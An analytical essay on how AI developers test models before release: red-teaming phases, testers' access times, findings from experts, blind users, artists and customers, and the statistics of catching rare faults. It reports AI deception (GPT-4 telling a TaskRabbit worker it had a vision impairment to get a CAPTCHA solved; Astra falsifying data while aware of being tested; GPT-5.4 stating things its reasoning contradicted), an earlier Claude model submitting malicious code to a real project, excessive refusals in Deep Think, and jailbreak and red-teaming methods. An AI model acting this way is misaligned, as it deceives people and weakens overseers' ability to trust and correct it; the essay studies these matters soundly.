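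This order is sensible because the first testers could influence the safeguards before OpenAI had finished building them, and the last could encounter problems that arise only in live conversation. For example, OpenAI saw signs that background noise and interruptions made the model's safeguards less reliable. A tester limited to one prompt and one reply has much less opportunity to interrupt. The drawback is that only the last phase closely resembled the product, and the system card does not give that phase's length.

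Some of the testing came too late to affect the first release. OpenAI launched GPT-4o with text output only on 13 May, while red teaming was still under way. METR and Apollo Research assessed the model after that launch, so their results could only confirm or call into question the decision to release the text version. Speech came later, so testers still had time to influence it. Red teaming of the API was still going on when OpenAI published the system card in August.

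### From reports to repeatable tests

A tester's report describes something that happened once, but OpenAI turns some reports into automated tests that it can run on later versions of the model without bringing the testers back.

OpenAI did this with DALL·E 3, an image generator that takes its instructions from a language model rather than directly from the user. Red teamers had found gaps in the protections against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images. For some of these areas, OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. For requests that broke the rules, a classifier based on GPT-4 then checked whether the language model refused them or rewrote them enough before passing them to DALL·E 3.

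The larger set of prompts gives a steadier score, but it contains few new ideas. OpenAI acknowledges that automated red teaming often repeats known strategies, or invents new ones that don't work. If a model turns ten of a tester's prompts into a thousand, most will probably still test the tester's original ideas. The DALL·E 3 test also checked the wording of requests rather than the finished pictures, so it could miss an innocent request that led to a bad image.

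GPT-4's testers found that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which rewrites data as letters, digits and a few symbols. This led OpenAI to study whether the model could encrypt or compress text so that another model could recover it. Raising a new question like this may be more valuable than supplying prompts, because a program that writes variations on known attacks is unlikely to suggest something entirely new to measure.

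By 2026 OpenAI was reusing old attacks on a large scale. It tried known jailbreaks on GPT-6 Astra and found no important loss of resistance. It also asked four outside red-teaming companies for records of their attacks, so that its staff could reproduce any that worked. None of the four found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, but OpenAI's own automated searches found some new jailbreaks, which it acted on.

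Tests built from old models' failures tend to make new models look better than they are. One set of jailbreak prompts for Astra came from automated attackers that OpenAI had instructed to defeat its earlier models. As OpenAI points out, those models did badly on these prompts, so a new model could beat them without being safer in general. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This is a good check on whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but the comparison with older models is still unfair.

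### How long testers get

The length of access is harder to establish, because developers report it in different ways or not at all. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and spot-checked its results. METR's own reports confirm two of the main entries, that METR received GPT-4.5 a week before release and GPT-5 four weeks before.

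Anthropic kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release testing altogether, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The reason is unclear from the article, but Anthropic had paused some outside cybersecurity tests after an earlier model submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's exercises.

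| Model and release date | Tester | Time before release | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint | METR, miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI's figure) or three weeks (METR's) | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Access from four weeks before release; three weeks of evaluation | METR, miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days | miclchen |
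| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI, a US government testing centre | One week, including at least 2–3 days of red teaming | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two checkpoints | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |
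| Claude Mythos 5.1, 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | None | eWeek |

The two figures for o3 match if OpenAI was counting working days. Testers can also have less time for testing than the period of access suggests. Apollo had Astra for three days, but had only two days of high-volume access to a version whose written reasoning it could read.

These figures all concern professional evaluators, because developers rarely publish how long customers and trusted testers had a model. Even for GPT-4o, OpenAI gives dates for the red team as a whole but not the hours each tester spent. Members of its Red Teaming Network may give only a few hours a year, so a campaign of nearly four months may include very little of any one person's time.

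The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days (four weeks) as appropriate for most systemic risks and methods of evaluation. GPT-5 is the only model in the table that meets this benchmark. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July, 20 business days before OpenAI released the model on 7 August, but the evaluation itself took three weeks. The UK institute had three days with Claude Opus 4.6, less than a sixth of the benchmark.

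The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.5 and o3, which came out before the code. The sample may also be unrepresentative, since miclchen could include only models with a published duration. Still, the newest entries are no better than the oldest. The evaluators who moved into Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026 have more time, but they mostly examine a company's practices or training rather than one model's launch.

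### What a short window leaves out

Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators given three weeks or less can usually find only the obvious problems. They can try simple prompts, existing attacks and public benchmarks, but they seldom have time to invent a test, adapt an old one or repeat one that failed for technical reasons. They may also lack time to build scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task. A model tested this way can look less capable than it is.

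Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. The UK institute could not complete its tests of how easily humans or software could monitor GPT-6 Astra during long tasks. In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task. But in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, the model's written reasoning showed awareness that it was being tested. Given this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

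Apollo's 10,000 runs also show that a short testing window can still produce a large sample. Evaluators can now collect so much output in a few days that they mainly lack time to think about it and devise the next experiment. Deeper access can compensate a little. For instance, evaluators who can see the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word need fewer samples to get a precise estimate. Confidential documents help less if evaluators don't have time to read them.

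A short test cannot reveal a problem that takes weeks to develop in the user, however much output testers collect. During early testing of GPT-4o, OpenAI noticed people using language that suggested a bond with the model, such as "This is our last day together." It considered these cases harmless but wanted to study how such effects develop over longer periods and among a wider range of users. If dependence typically appears after a month of daily conversation, a thousand people who each use the model for a week will show almost none of it. Short tests are even less informative when the model can remember personal details, because it will have stored few of them after three days.

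OpenAI has since tried to speed up the process with simulated users. Its tests for GPT-6 Astra include long, adversarial conversations about emotional reliance, in which the simulated user responds to the model. These tests can show whether the model encourages attachment, but not whether a real person would become attached or what that person would stop doing as a result.

Some tests require waiting. In a study of GPT-4o's power to persuade, OpenAI surveyed participants again a week after they had heard the model's political messages, and measured lasting effects of less than 1% in either direction. METR's entire access to GPT-4.5 also lasted a week.

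### When the tested version is not the released one

Longer access takes up more of the developer's staff time and can delay a release. Charnock and colleagues add that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the testers end up with an outdated version. A developer can send newer checkpoints as it makes them, but the testers then have to spend part of their remaining time repeating earlier work.

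A model can change a lot between early testing and release. In OpenAI's tests, an early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice 83% of the time, and the released version did so 98%. On questions about a speaker's personal traits, such as intelligence or accent, the share of appropriate responses rose from 60% to 84%. A report on the early version would have made the released product sound considerably worse than it was.

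Testers may also miss abilities that later training adds and faults that repairs introduce. To stop GPT-4o from imitating users' voices, OpenAI added a filter that ends the conversation when the model's voice strays from the preset one. The company acknowledged that the filter might end more conversations than necessary when people weren't speaking English. People who tested the model before OpenAI built the filter couldn't have reported that problem.

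Testers often can't tell which flaws will remain after release. When the UK institute tested Astra, up to 80% of the summaries of the model's reasoning were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. The institute could say only that this might undermine monitoring if it continued after release.

An unchanged model can become part of a different product. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added a system card appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An early tester might have examined the exact version of Astra that OpenAI released without ever seeing it work unattended for a week with access to someone's email.

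## What have early testers found before release?

The most detailed public accounts of what invited testers found date from 2023 and 2024, and most come from OpenAI. Since then, developers have often announced how many testers they had, or quoted a few satisfied ones, without listing what the others reported. The older accounts cover models that are now obsolete, but they still give the best picture of which problems different kinds of tester notice.

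### Experts on GPT-4 and GPT-4V

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares GPT-4-early, which had been trained to follow instructions but had few safeguards, with GPT-4-launch, the version released to the public. Outside experts tested GPT-4-early and some earlier versions of GPT-4-launch.

Weapons experts put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research sooner with GPT-4, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. However, the model was often vague or wrong, especially in long answers, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. Its mistakes tended to sound convincing, so an untrained tester might have reported instructions as dangerous when an expert saw that they would not work.

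Cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain flaws in short programs but was poor at exploiting them. It wrote realistic phishing emails once a tester had given it some background on the target. Another tester connected the model to chemistry tools and used it to find a purchasable substitute for a leukaemia drug. The tester then tried to order one of the suggested compounds. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the tester's home, and OpenAI could not establish why. If the supplier's checks were at fault, testing GPT-4 alone would not have revealed this.

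The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and acquire resources without help. In one exercise, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model said it had a vision impairment. ARC concluded that the versions it tested could not manage the whole task of copying themselves and acquiring resources. But OpenAI did not let ARC train the model further or test the version it released, which could handle longer texts and was sometimes better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require both.

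OpenAI published pairs of answers from GPT-4-early and GPT-4-launch to show what had changed. GPT-4-early complied with requests for ways to kill many people cheaply and to hide self-harm, and GPT-4-launch refused both. But when asked, GPT-4-launch still wrote an antisemitic statement worded to get past Twitter's moderators and offered to help with a program that rated people's attractiveness by race and gender. OpenAI picked the examples by hand, so they do not show how common such answers were.

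OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the previous model, to respond to requests for disallowed content. It also followed OpenAI's policies 29% more often on sensitive subjects such as medical advice and self-harm. These figures are good evidence that GPT-4 was safer than GPT-3.5, but weak evidence that the red teamers made it safer. The comparison is with GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4-early, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 on prompts from ordinary users and other models as well as from red teamers.

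According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), medically trained testers found that GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that could interpret pictures, could answer a question about a scan correctly and then get the same question wrong when asked again. It could also confuse left and right. Scans conventionally show the patient facing the viewer, so the right side of the image is the left side of the body, and a surgeon who confuses the two may operate on a healthy kidney. Other testers saw the model misidentify drugs from diagrams of their chemical structure and combine neighbouring labels in a scientific figure into terms that don't exist.

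OpenAI responded to the medical findings only by warning that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical use. To address stereotypes, it trained the model to refuse requests for unfounded guesses about people in pictures, which early versions had often made. OpenAI called this approach conservative and hoped the model could later answer some questions about people in low-risk contexts.

### GPT-4o's voice and Sora's filters

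During testing, GPT-4o occasionally imitated users' voices. This could happen in an ordinary conversation, without anyone attacking the model. OpenAI did not say how many times it happened, or whether a red teamer or an employee noticed it first.

OpenAI added the voice filter and also trained the model on answers in the preset voices. In the company's own tests, the filter caught every meaningful deviation from those voices. About 96% of its alarms were correct in English conversations, and 95% in other languages. Few findings from these programs have such a complete public record of the fault, the fix and how well the fix worked.

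GPT-4o's red teamers also heard it speak some foreign languages with a non-native accent. They got it to repeat false claims and produce conspiracy theories, and worried that these would be more persuasive spoken than written, especially in an emotional tone. In OpenAI's persuasion study of more than 3,800 participants, GPT-4o's audio clips shifted political opinions 78% as much as clips by humans, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with another person. These results are only mildly reassuring because they compare the model's speech with human speech, not with text.

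OpenAI recruited red teamers in nine countries to test Sora, and they examined more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. An earlier group had tried the model without the product's protections. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the later group found that certain fictional and professional settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They also found gaps in the filters on uploads and outputs. Some of these gaps let people edit a harmless upload into a prohibited video.

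The editing problem is the kind that patient testers can find. A filter may classify each request correctly and still fail to detect where a series of requests is heading, and a standard list of single prompts would not reveal this. Before the release, OpenAI tightened its filters and blocklists and applied stricter limits to uploads that showed people. In its own evaluation, the combined filters stopped 97.6% of about 200 violating samples of nudity or suggestive content, so roughly five got through.

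Expert testing had grown by the time OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 9,000 hours on it, according to the system card, as quoted by CyberScoop. They prioritized subjects such as violent attack planning, jailbreaks, prompt injection and biological weapons. That averages about 22 hours per person, which is enough to try many ideas but probably not enough to become very familiar with a new model. The total also doesn't show how much the testers found.

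### Blind and low-vision users

Be My Eyes, which makes tools for visually impaired people, built GPT-4V into an assistant that describes photos from a user's phone. Nearly 200 blind and low-vision people tried it between March and early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000 people, who together requested an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

The testers' main concern was that the assistant made basic errors, sometimes with complete confidence. One tester said it had "very confidently" described a menu item that wasn't there. Someone who can't read the menu has to find such a mistake another way, perhaps by trying to order the dish. The testers probably missed many errors that nobody around them corrected, so their complaints prove that the problem existed but set only a lower limit on how often it occurred.

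Be My Eyes was encouraged that OpenAI made the errors rarer and less severe during the pilot, and testers noticed that the assistant got better at reading text. OpenAI's account includes no error rate for the start or end of the pilot. Be My Eyes still warned users not to rely on the assistant to read prescriptions, check ingredients for allergens or cross the street, and let them switch to a human volunteer at any time.

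The testers also repeatedly asked what people looked like, whether people they met, people in social media posts, relatives who had died, or themselves. Sighted people get this information at a glance. OpenAI had reasons to forbid this use, including concerns about privacy, privacy laws, and biased descriptions. It had trained GPT-4V to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone in a photo.

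OpenAI told Be My Eyes users that it was working on a way for the assistant to describe faces without naming anyone. This was a compromise, since many testers presumably wanted the assistant to identify people they knew. OpenAI said it hoped to allow identification someday.

The blind testers reported GPT-4V's failure to describe a stranger's face as a flaw in the product, while a red teamer who got it to give such a description might well have reported a failure of the safeguards. Developers need to hear from both kinds of tester. A program with only misuse experts would probably not have discovered how much the restriction reduced the product's usefulness to blind people.

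### Ordinary early use

OpenAI also gave GPT-4V to more than a thousand alpha testers over three months. It analysed samples of their traffic from July and August 2023 instead of relying on what they chose to report. It was particularly interested in requests to identify people, give medical advice or solve CAPTCHAs.

In a fifth of the sampled prompts, users asked for a general description or explanation of a picture, such as what something was or who was in it. A closer look revealed questions about diagnoses, treatments and medication, and several kinds of privacy problem. OpenAI used the data to refine its tests and safeguards.

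Looking at the traffic reveals habits that collecting comments would miss, because nobody who asks a chatbot about a rash thinks of it as a bug to report. But the traffic does not show what happened next, such as whether the person put off seeing a doctor. OpenAI also did not publish the share of prompts that were medical, so outsiders can't tell whether it was one in ten or one in a thousand. Those shares would call for very different precautions.

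The artists who had early access to Sora used it heavily. OpenAI counted more than 500,000 requests over nine months from just over 300 users in more than 60 countries. That is an average of about 1,700 requests each, or six a day, though use was surely uneven. Some of these artists leaked access to Sora in protest at the program. OpenAI's summary of what it learned from the artists does not mention the leak.

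The artists explained how Sora's watermark, a visible sign that a video was made by AI, limited their work, so OpenAI decided to let paying users download videos without it. The files would still contain C2PA data, a hidden record of where a video came from. OpenAI also concluded that artists needed more freedom with some sensitive subjects than it would allow in ChatGPT.

The red teamers' findings thus led OpenAI to make Sora's filters stricter, while the artists' comments led it to loosen its rules. Getting such opposing feedback is probably healthy. But the watermark decision had a downside for people who come across Sora videos in their social media feeds. They have lost the most obvious clue that the videos are artificial, and the program had no testers whose role was to watch other people's videos.

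### Customers

Companies that build products on AI models test new ones to decide whether to switch. Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how four of these companies tried Claude Opus 4.6 in the days before its release in February 2026: Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers; Bolt and Lovable, which help people build apps and websites; and Shopify, which runs software for online shops.

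Harvey had experienced lawyers try Opus 4.6 and also ran it on BigLaw Bench, Harvey's own test of legal work. The model scored 90.2%, making it the first Anthropic model to pass 90%, and got perfect marks on 40% of the tasks. Bolt used an automated test of qualities such as bug fixing and design, and its staff built trial apps by hand. They kept their first impressions to themselves so that they wouldn't influence one another, a simple precaution that other programs could copy. Lovable combined benchmarks with "vibe checks", in which engineers build something and see how the model feels to work with. At Shopify, an engineer had the model translate a large software library into another programming language and check the result against the library's existing tests.

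These tests are serious, and in some respects more realistic than a red team's, but the published results are hard to interpret. At Bolt, for example, Opus 4.6 immediately diagnosed a bug that the previous model had tried and failed to fix more than five times. This is impressive, but a task chosen because the old model failed at it can only reveal an improvement. To find out whether the new model had become worse at anything, Bolt would have to try tasks that the old one did well. Its automated tests may have included such tasks.

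Another Shopify engineer asked the model to move something from a page to a menu and was delighted when it added many details he had not requested. Someone who only wanted the item moved might have complained about the additions.

Anthropic wrote that not all the feedback was glowing and that testers' candour helped shape the final model, but it gave no example of a criticism or a resulting change. It also did not say how many customers took part. If 40 did, the other 36 could have been just as pleased as the four satisfied companies, or they could have found serious faults. Because a developer can choose to quote only praise, the article cannot show how often customers were dissatisfied.

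Ben Lafferty, an engineer at Shopify, unintentionally gave the best hint of what early testers have found. He said this was one of the first early access periods in which he had no substantial feedback to give, which implies that he usually had some. Anthropic presumably has a record of those earlier complaints, and even a count of them, without names or details, would be more informative than the testimonials.

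Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI collected comments on real uses of the model from nearly 200 early-access partners, according to its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Giving the number of partners is an improvement on Anthropic's article, which has no such total. Readers would also need to know how many partners found a problem to work out what share did.

### Google's trusted testers

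When Google announced its Gemini models in December 2023, it held back the largest, Gemini Ultra, to complete safety tests. Axios' *Google shows off Gemini, its latest bid to keep pace with OpenAI* (2023) reported that Google promised early access to selected customers, developers, partners and safety experts. Google's *Bard gets its biggest upgrade yet with Gemini* said the company would also soon start a trusted tester program for Bard Advanced, the chatbot that would run on Ultra. Google released the chatbot in early 2024 as Gemini Advanced and said it had conducted extensive checks, including external red teaming, and had refined the model using human feedback.

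Google published more about testing by its own staff. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report on the models, reports that 164 employees from 65 offices in 24 countries submitted more than 1,400 queries or conversations. In a separate trial, tens of thousands of employees tried Gemini Advanced within 14 hours and produced 100,000 queries or conversations. Google analysed just over 190 survey responses and held 11 interviews, so at most about one in a hundred of these employees answered the survey.

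The report discloses some weaknesses, such as simple jailbreaks that worked on early versions of the model and that Google fixed in later ones. This finding came from exercises that combined Google's specialists with outside experts, and the report does not attribute it to either group. The report gives more detail about how Google selected the independent groups that tested Ultra, and which subjects they covered, than about anything its trusted testers told Google.

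Google also said little about what testers found in Deep Think, a version of Gemini 2.5 that works through several lines of reasoning at once. It first gave the model to a small group of trusted testers through its API, according to Android Central's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think is finally heading to Google AI Ultra users*. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan got it in August 2025. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* states that the release "incorporates feedback from early trusted testers" and cites their feedback as a measure of the model's improvement since May. It does not say what the testers criticised or what Google changed.

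Google did publish one clear weakness in Deep Think, which refused too many harmless requests. It did 9.9% worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro at following instructions while remaining safe. This figure comes from automated tests, according to Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). The trusted testers may well have complained about the same thing. A comparison would have been useful, because complaints from them would suggest that the automated test measures something people care about.

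Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* introduces early testers through examples of how they were using the model. Such examples can show that a mathematician or an engineer found a use for it, but not how many others gave up. Google's product teams may have pages of useful criticism from testers, and may have acted on it, but outsiders can learn almost nothing about early testing from the fact that it took place.

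### Is red teaming "security theater"?

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises, including those on GPT-4, Microsoft's Bing Chat and two of Anthropic's early Claude models, and surveyed 104 research papers. They described the way companies and governments talk about red teaming as "security theater", a term for measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

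Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises. All six uncovered problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision to withhold the model. Only half produced published examples of what the testers had found. It was often hard to tell whether the developer had fixed the problems, because companies followed no common standard for reporting fixes. The researchers concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on security theater. Their criticism was of this broad claim, since they also found that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to miss.

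The findings from Sora and GPT-4o support this more favourable part of their verdict. Red teamers found gaps in Sora's filters, and OpenAI closed some of them before the public could use the product. OpenAI also added a filter that GPT-4o needed. These changes made the products somewhat safer, even if OpenAI also got publicity from the testing.

No exercise stopped a release, but this is weaker evidence than it first appears that the testing was for show. If testers find problems and the developer fixes them, releasing the model may be the right decision. It would be more worrying if testers had found a serious problem that the developer could not fix, and the release went ahead on schedule. Public accounts rarely give enough detail to tell whether this has happened.

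Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good track records to predict how the launch might speed up competition between AI developers, which could lead them to neglect safety. The forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce this effect. OpenAI, which had already spent six months on safety work, released the model in March 2023. The forecast does not seem to have changed the date, though OpenAI had asked about only one consequence of the launch and was entitled to weigh others.

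*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account by Microsoft's red team of its own work, also acknowledges "a healthy dose of skepticism" about how effective current red-teaming efforts are.

The criticism that early testing is theater applies more to what some companies publish about it than to the testing itself. Outsiders have something to check in OpenAI's account of GPT-4o's voice and in the refusal rates that SecureBio measured for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. They have to take it on trust when Google writes that a release incorporates testers' feedback, or when Anthropic writes that candid feedback makes a difference. Such statements should not reassure anyone much, because a company that had ignored its testers could have published them too, though the testing behind them may have been excellent.

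### Which testers find which problems?

The programs used different models and methods, so they are not a fair contest between kinds of tester. They do suggest what each kind is good for:

| Kind of tester | Good at finding | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and red teamers | Mistakes that look right to everyone else, and ways round a safeguard | How often ordinary users would meet the problem |
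| People with a particular need | Which errors matter in daily life, and what a restriction costs | Errors they have no means of checking |
| Ordinary early users | What people actually ask for, if the developer studies the traffic | Whether a convincing answer was wrong |
| Customers | Whether the model does their own work better than the last one | Harm to people outside their business |

The time testers have also affects what they can find. Feffer and colleagues report that paid members of the public, who typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, tended to repeat attacks that worked easily and might leave harder ones untried. They saw no exercise that gave such a group both freedom and plenty of time. The artists who used Sora for nine months came fairly close to having both, but they were there to make films rather than look for faults.

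GPT-4V is the best example of why it helps to combine different groups of testers, because experts, blind users and a thousand ordinary alpha testers all tried it within the same few months. Doctors found that its medical answers were unreliable, and the alpha testers' traffic showed that people asked it medical questions. OpenAI needed both findings to know that it had a problem. The unreliable answers would have mattered little if nobody asked for them, and a developer reading only the traffic could easily have mistaken a fluent answer about a scan for a correct one.

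## How rare a problem can a small group of testers find?

Testers' chance of seeing a problem depends on how often it occurs and how many requests they make. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one request in 1,000, and 100 testers make one request each. Each tester has a 99.9% chance of getting a harmless answer. The chance that all 100 do is 0.999^100, or about 90%, so the group has only about a 10% chance of seeing the problem.

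If a problem occurs with probability p in each trial and the testers run n independent trials, the chance that they see it at least once (their detection probability) is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Independent trials | Problem occurs 1 time in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
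| 1 million | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 10% |

Serious faults in released models can be rare enough to fall on the right of this table. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to check about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In every 100,000 answers, the model presented something as true about 322 times although its own reasoning indicated otherwise. It encouraged harmful emotional dependence 32 times and gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide about four times.

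Testers would need about 930 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of the made-up facts, 9,300 for the emotional dependence and 81,000 for the self-harm. A hundred people could come across the made-up facts in an afternoon. They would probably never see the self-harm in ordinary use, though at the same rate a billion answers would include about 37,000 cases.

### The rule of three

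Developers often have to reason in the other direction, estimating how common a problem could still be when their testers have reported no cases of it. Hanley and Lippman-Hand gave doctors a simple rule for this in 1983: if none of n patients has a given complication, one can be 95% confident that the risk is at most about 3/n.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) explains where the three comes from. The upper limit is the risk p at which a clean record across n patients would have only a 5% chance, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for a small p the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The shortcut is reasonably accurate even for small groups. With 20 patients it gives 15%, and the exact answer is 14%.

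Eypasch, a surgeon in Cologne, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. No patient in any series had died or lost a limb because the surgeon injured a major blood vessel. Depending on the size of the series, these results were compatible with a risk of up to 4 in 1,000 or up to 12 in 100. Eypasch thought it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such series.

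The limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the test record, and the true rate may be far lower. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) objects that cautious upper limits ignore what people already know and can mislead anyone who uses them in further calculations. The objection applies to AI models too. If the last model misbehaved once in 100,000 answers and 300 trials of a similar new one find no misbehavior, it would be a mistake to plan for a rate of 1%. But knowledge of earlier models helps least with problems that are new to a model, which early access is partly meant to find.

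### Are five testers enough?

Designers of ordinary software have long been content with much smaller groups. *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) analysed 11 studies in which people looked for flaws in an interface by using or inspecting it. In its model, which has the same form as the detection probability, i testers find N(1 − (1 − λ)ⁱ) problems, where N is the total number of problems and λ is the chance that one tester finds the average problem. λ averaged 31% across the studies, so five testers should find 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%, of the problems. People usually quote this as about 85%.

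Nielsen later popularised the idea that five users are enough. Its appeal was mainly economic. In Nielsen and Landauer's example of a medium-sized project, the ratio of benefits to costs was highest with four evaluators, although up to 16 were still worth paying for.

In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 people on one system and then drew random groups from them. The average group of five found about 85% of the problems, according to Fox (2015), but some groups found 99% and others only 55%. The worst group of ten found 80%, and the worst group of 20 found 95%. A company that tests with one group of five doesn't know whether that group found more problems than most would.

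Even these percentages are too high, because they are based only on problems that at least one of the 60 people encountered. A problem that affects one user in 100 has a 55% chance of affecting none of the 60. It would then be missing from the total, so a group that overlooked it could still score 99%.

Nielsen and Landauer's λ also varied widely between products, from 12% to 58%, so five testers could expect to find anywhere from 47% to 99% of the problems. The lowest figure came from a suite of office programs, where 15 users found 145 problems, 76 of which affected only one user each. Nielsen and Landauer took this as a sign that more users would have found more problems. A general-purpose AI model has far more uses than an office suite, so its λ is probably lower still.

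Problems within a product also differ in how easy they are to find. Suppose half are easy and half are hard, and each tester has a 60% chance of finding any given easy problem and a 2% chance of finding any given hard one. The average is 31%, as in Nielsen and Landauer's data. But five testers would find 99% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones, or about 54% overall, because they would keep rediscovering the easy ones.

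So five users may well be enough to reveal a confusing button, since it will confuse about one person in three. By the same formula, they have a 0.05% chance of meeting a fault that affects one person in 10,000. A designer can also accept missing 15% of the confusing buttons and fix them in the next version, but a developer can't accept missing a route to a biological weapon.

For products with two distinct groups of users, Nielsen (2000) recommended testing three or four people from each group, and for products with more groups, three from each, because the groups' findings would overlap. This is reasonable for a menu that everyone sees, but less so for a language model that might give bad medical advice only in Swahili, because testing it in English and Korean would barely help to find the fault.

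### Half a million requests from 300 people

The formulas so far assume that trials are independent, like coin tosses, but requests from one person are not. Someone who makes films about the sea will ask for waves over and over, probably in similar words, and may never ask for a crowd or a face. A developer learns less from that person's hundredth request than from a new person's first.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n requests come from people who make m requests each, the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where ρ measures how alike one person's requests are in whether they trigger the problem. At ρ = 0, they are no more alike than requests from different people, and every request counts in full. At ρ = 1, either all of a person's requests trigger the problem or none do, so each person's requests count as one.

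Take the 500,000 requests that OpenAI counted from about 300 artists with early access to Sora, or about 1,670 each. Suppose that none of those requests had triggered a particular fault. The rule of three then gives very different limits for different values of ρ:

| Assumption | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|---|
| All requests are independent (ρ = 0) | 500,000 | 6 per million |
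| ρ = 0.01 | About 28,000 | About 0.01% |
| ρ = 0.1 | About 3,000 | About 0.1% |
| Only people count (ρ = 1) | 300 | 1% |

A modest correlation of 0.1 thus makes the limit more than 150 times higher. It also means that additional requests from the same people add almost no information. If the 300 artists had made a million requests instead of half a million, the effective sample size would have risen from about 2,984 to 2,992. Recruiting another 300 artists who used Sora just as much would have doubled the effective sample size.

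The value of ρ depends on the fault. A random glitch that can spoil any video has a ρ near zero, so heavy use by a few people is a good way to find it. A fault that appears only with Arabic lettering has a much higher ρ, because some people use it all the time and most never do. OpenAI has not published a correlation for any kind of fault in Sora, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. The formula also assumes that every tester makes the same number of requests. If a few enthusiasts made most of them, the effective sample was smaller than the formula gives.

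The limits are worse for previews open only to organisations. If each of the 20 or so partners in the GPT-5.6 Sol preview counts as one trial, a problem that none of them met could still affect up to 14% of similar organisations. Some partners may have had hundreds of employees using the model, which would help them find random glitches but not faults that depend on how an organisation sets up the model.

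All these calculations also assume that someone notices the fault. Nielsen and Landauer point out that finding a usability problem requires a user to run into it and the person running the test to realise what happened. An invented legal citation is harder to recognise than a failed video. If testers recognise and report only one case in ten, every limit in the table becomes ten times higher.

### Repeating the same request

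Repeating a request does reveal a lot about that request, because language models choose their words partly at random and can refuse it once but grant it later. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), researchers gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, 5,694 prompts from a safety test. With five attempts per prompt, 771 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 attempts, 1,554 did, although the overall share of unsafe answers stayed at about 7.5%. Of the prompts that had looked safe after five attempts, 16% later failed.

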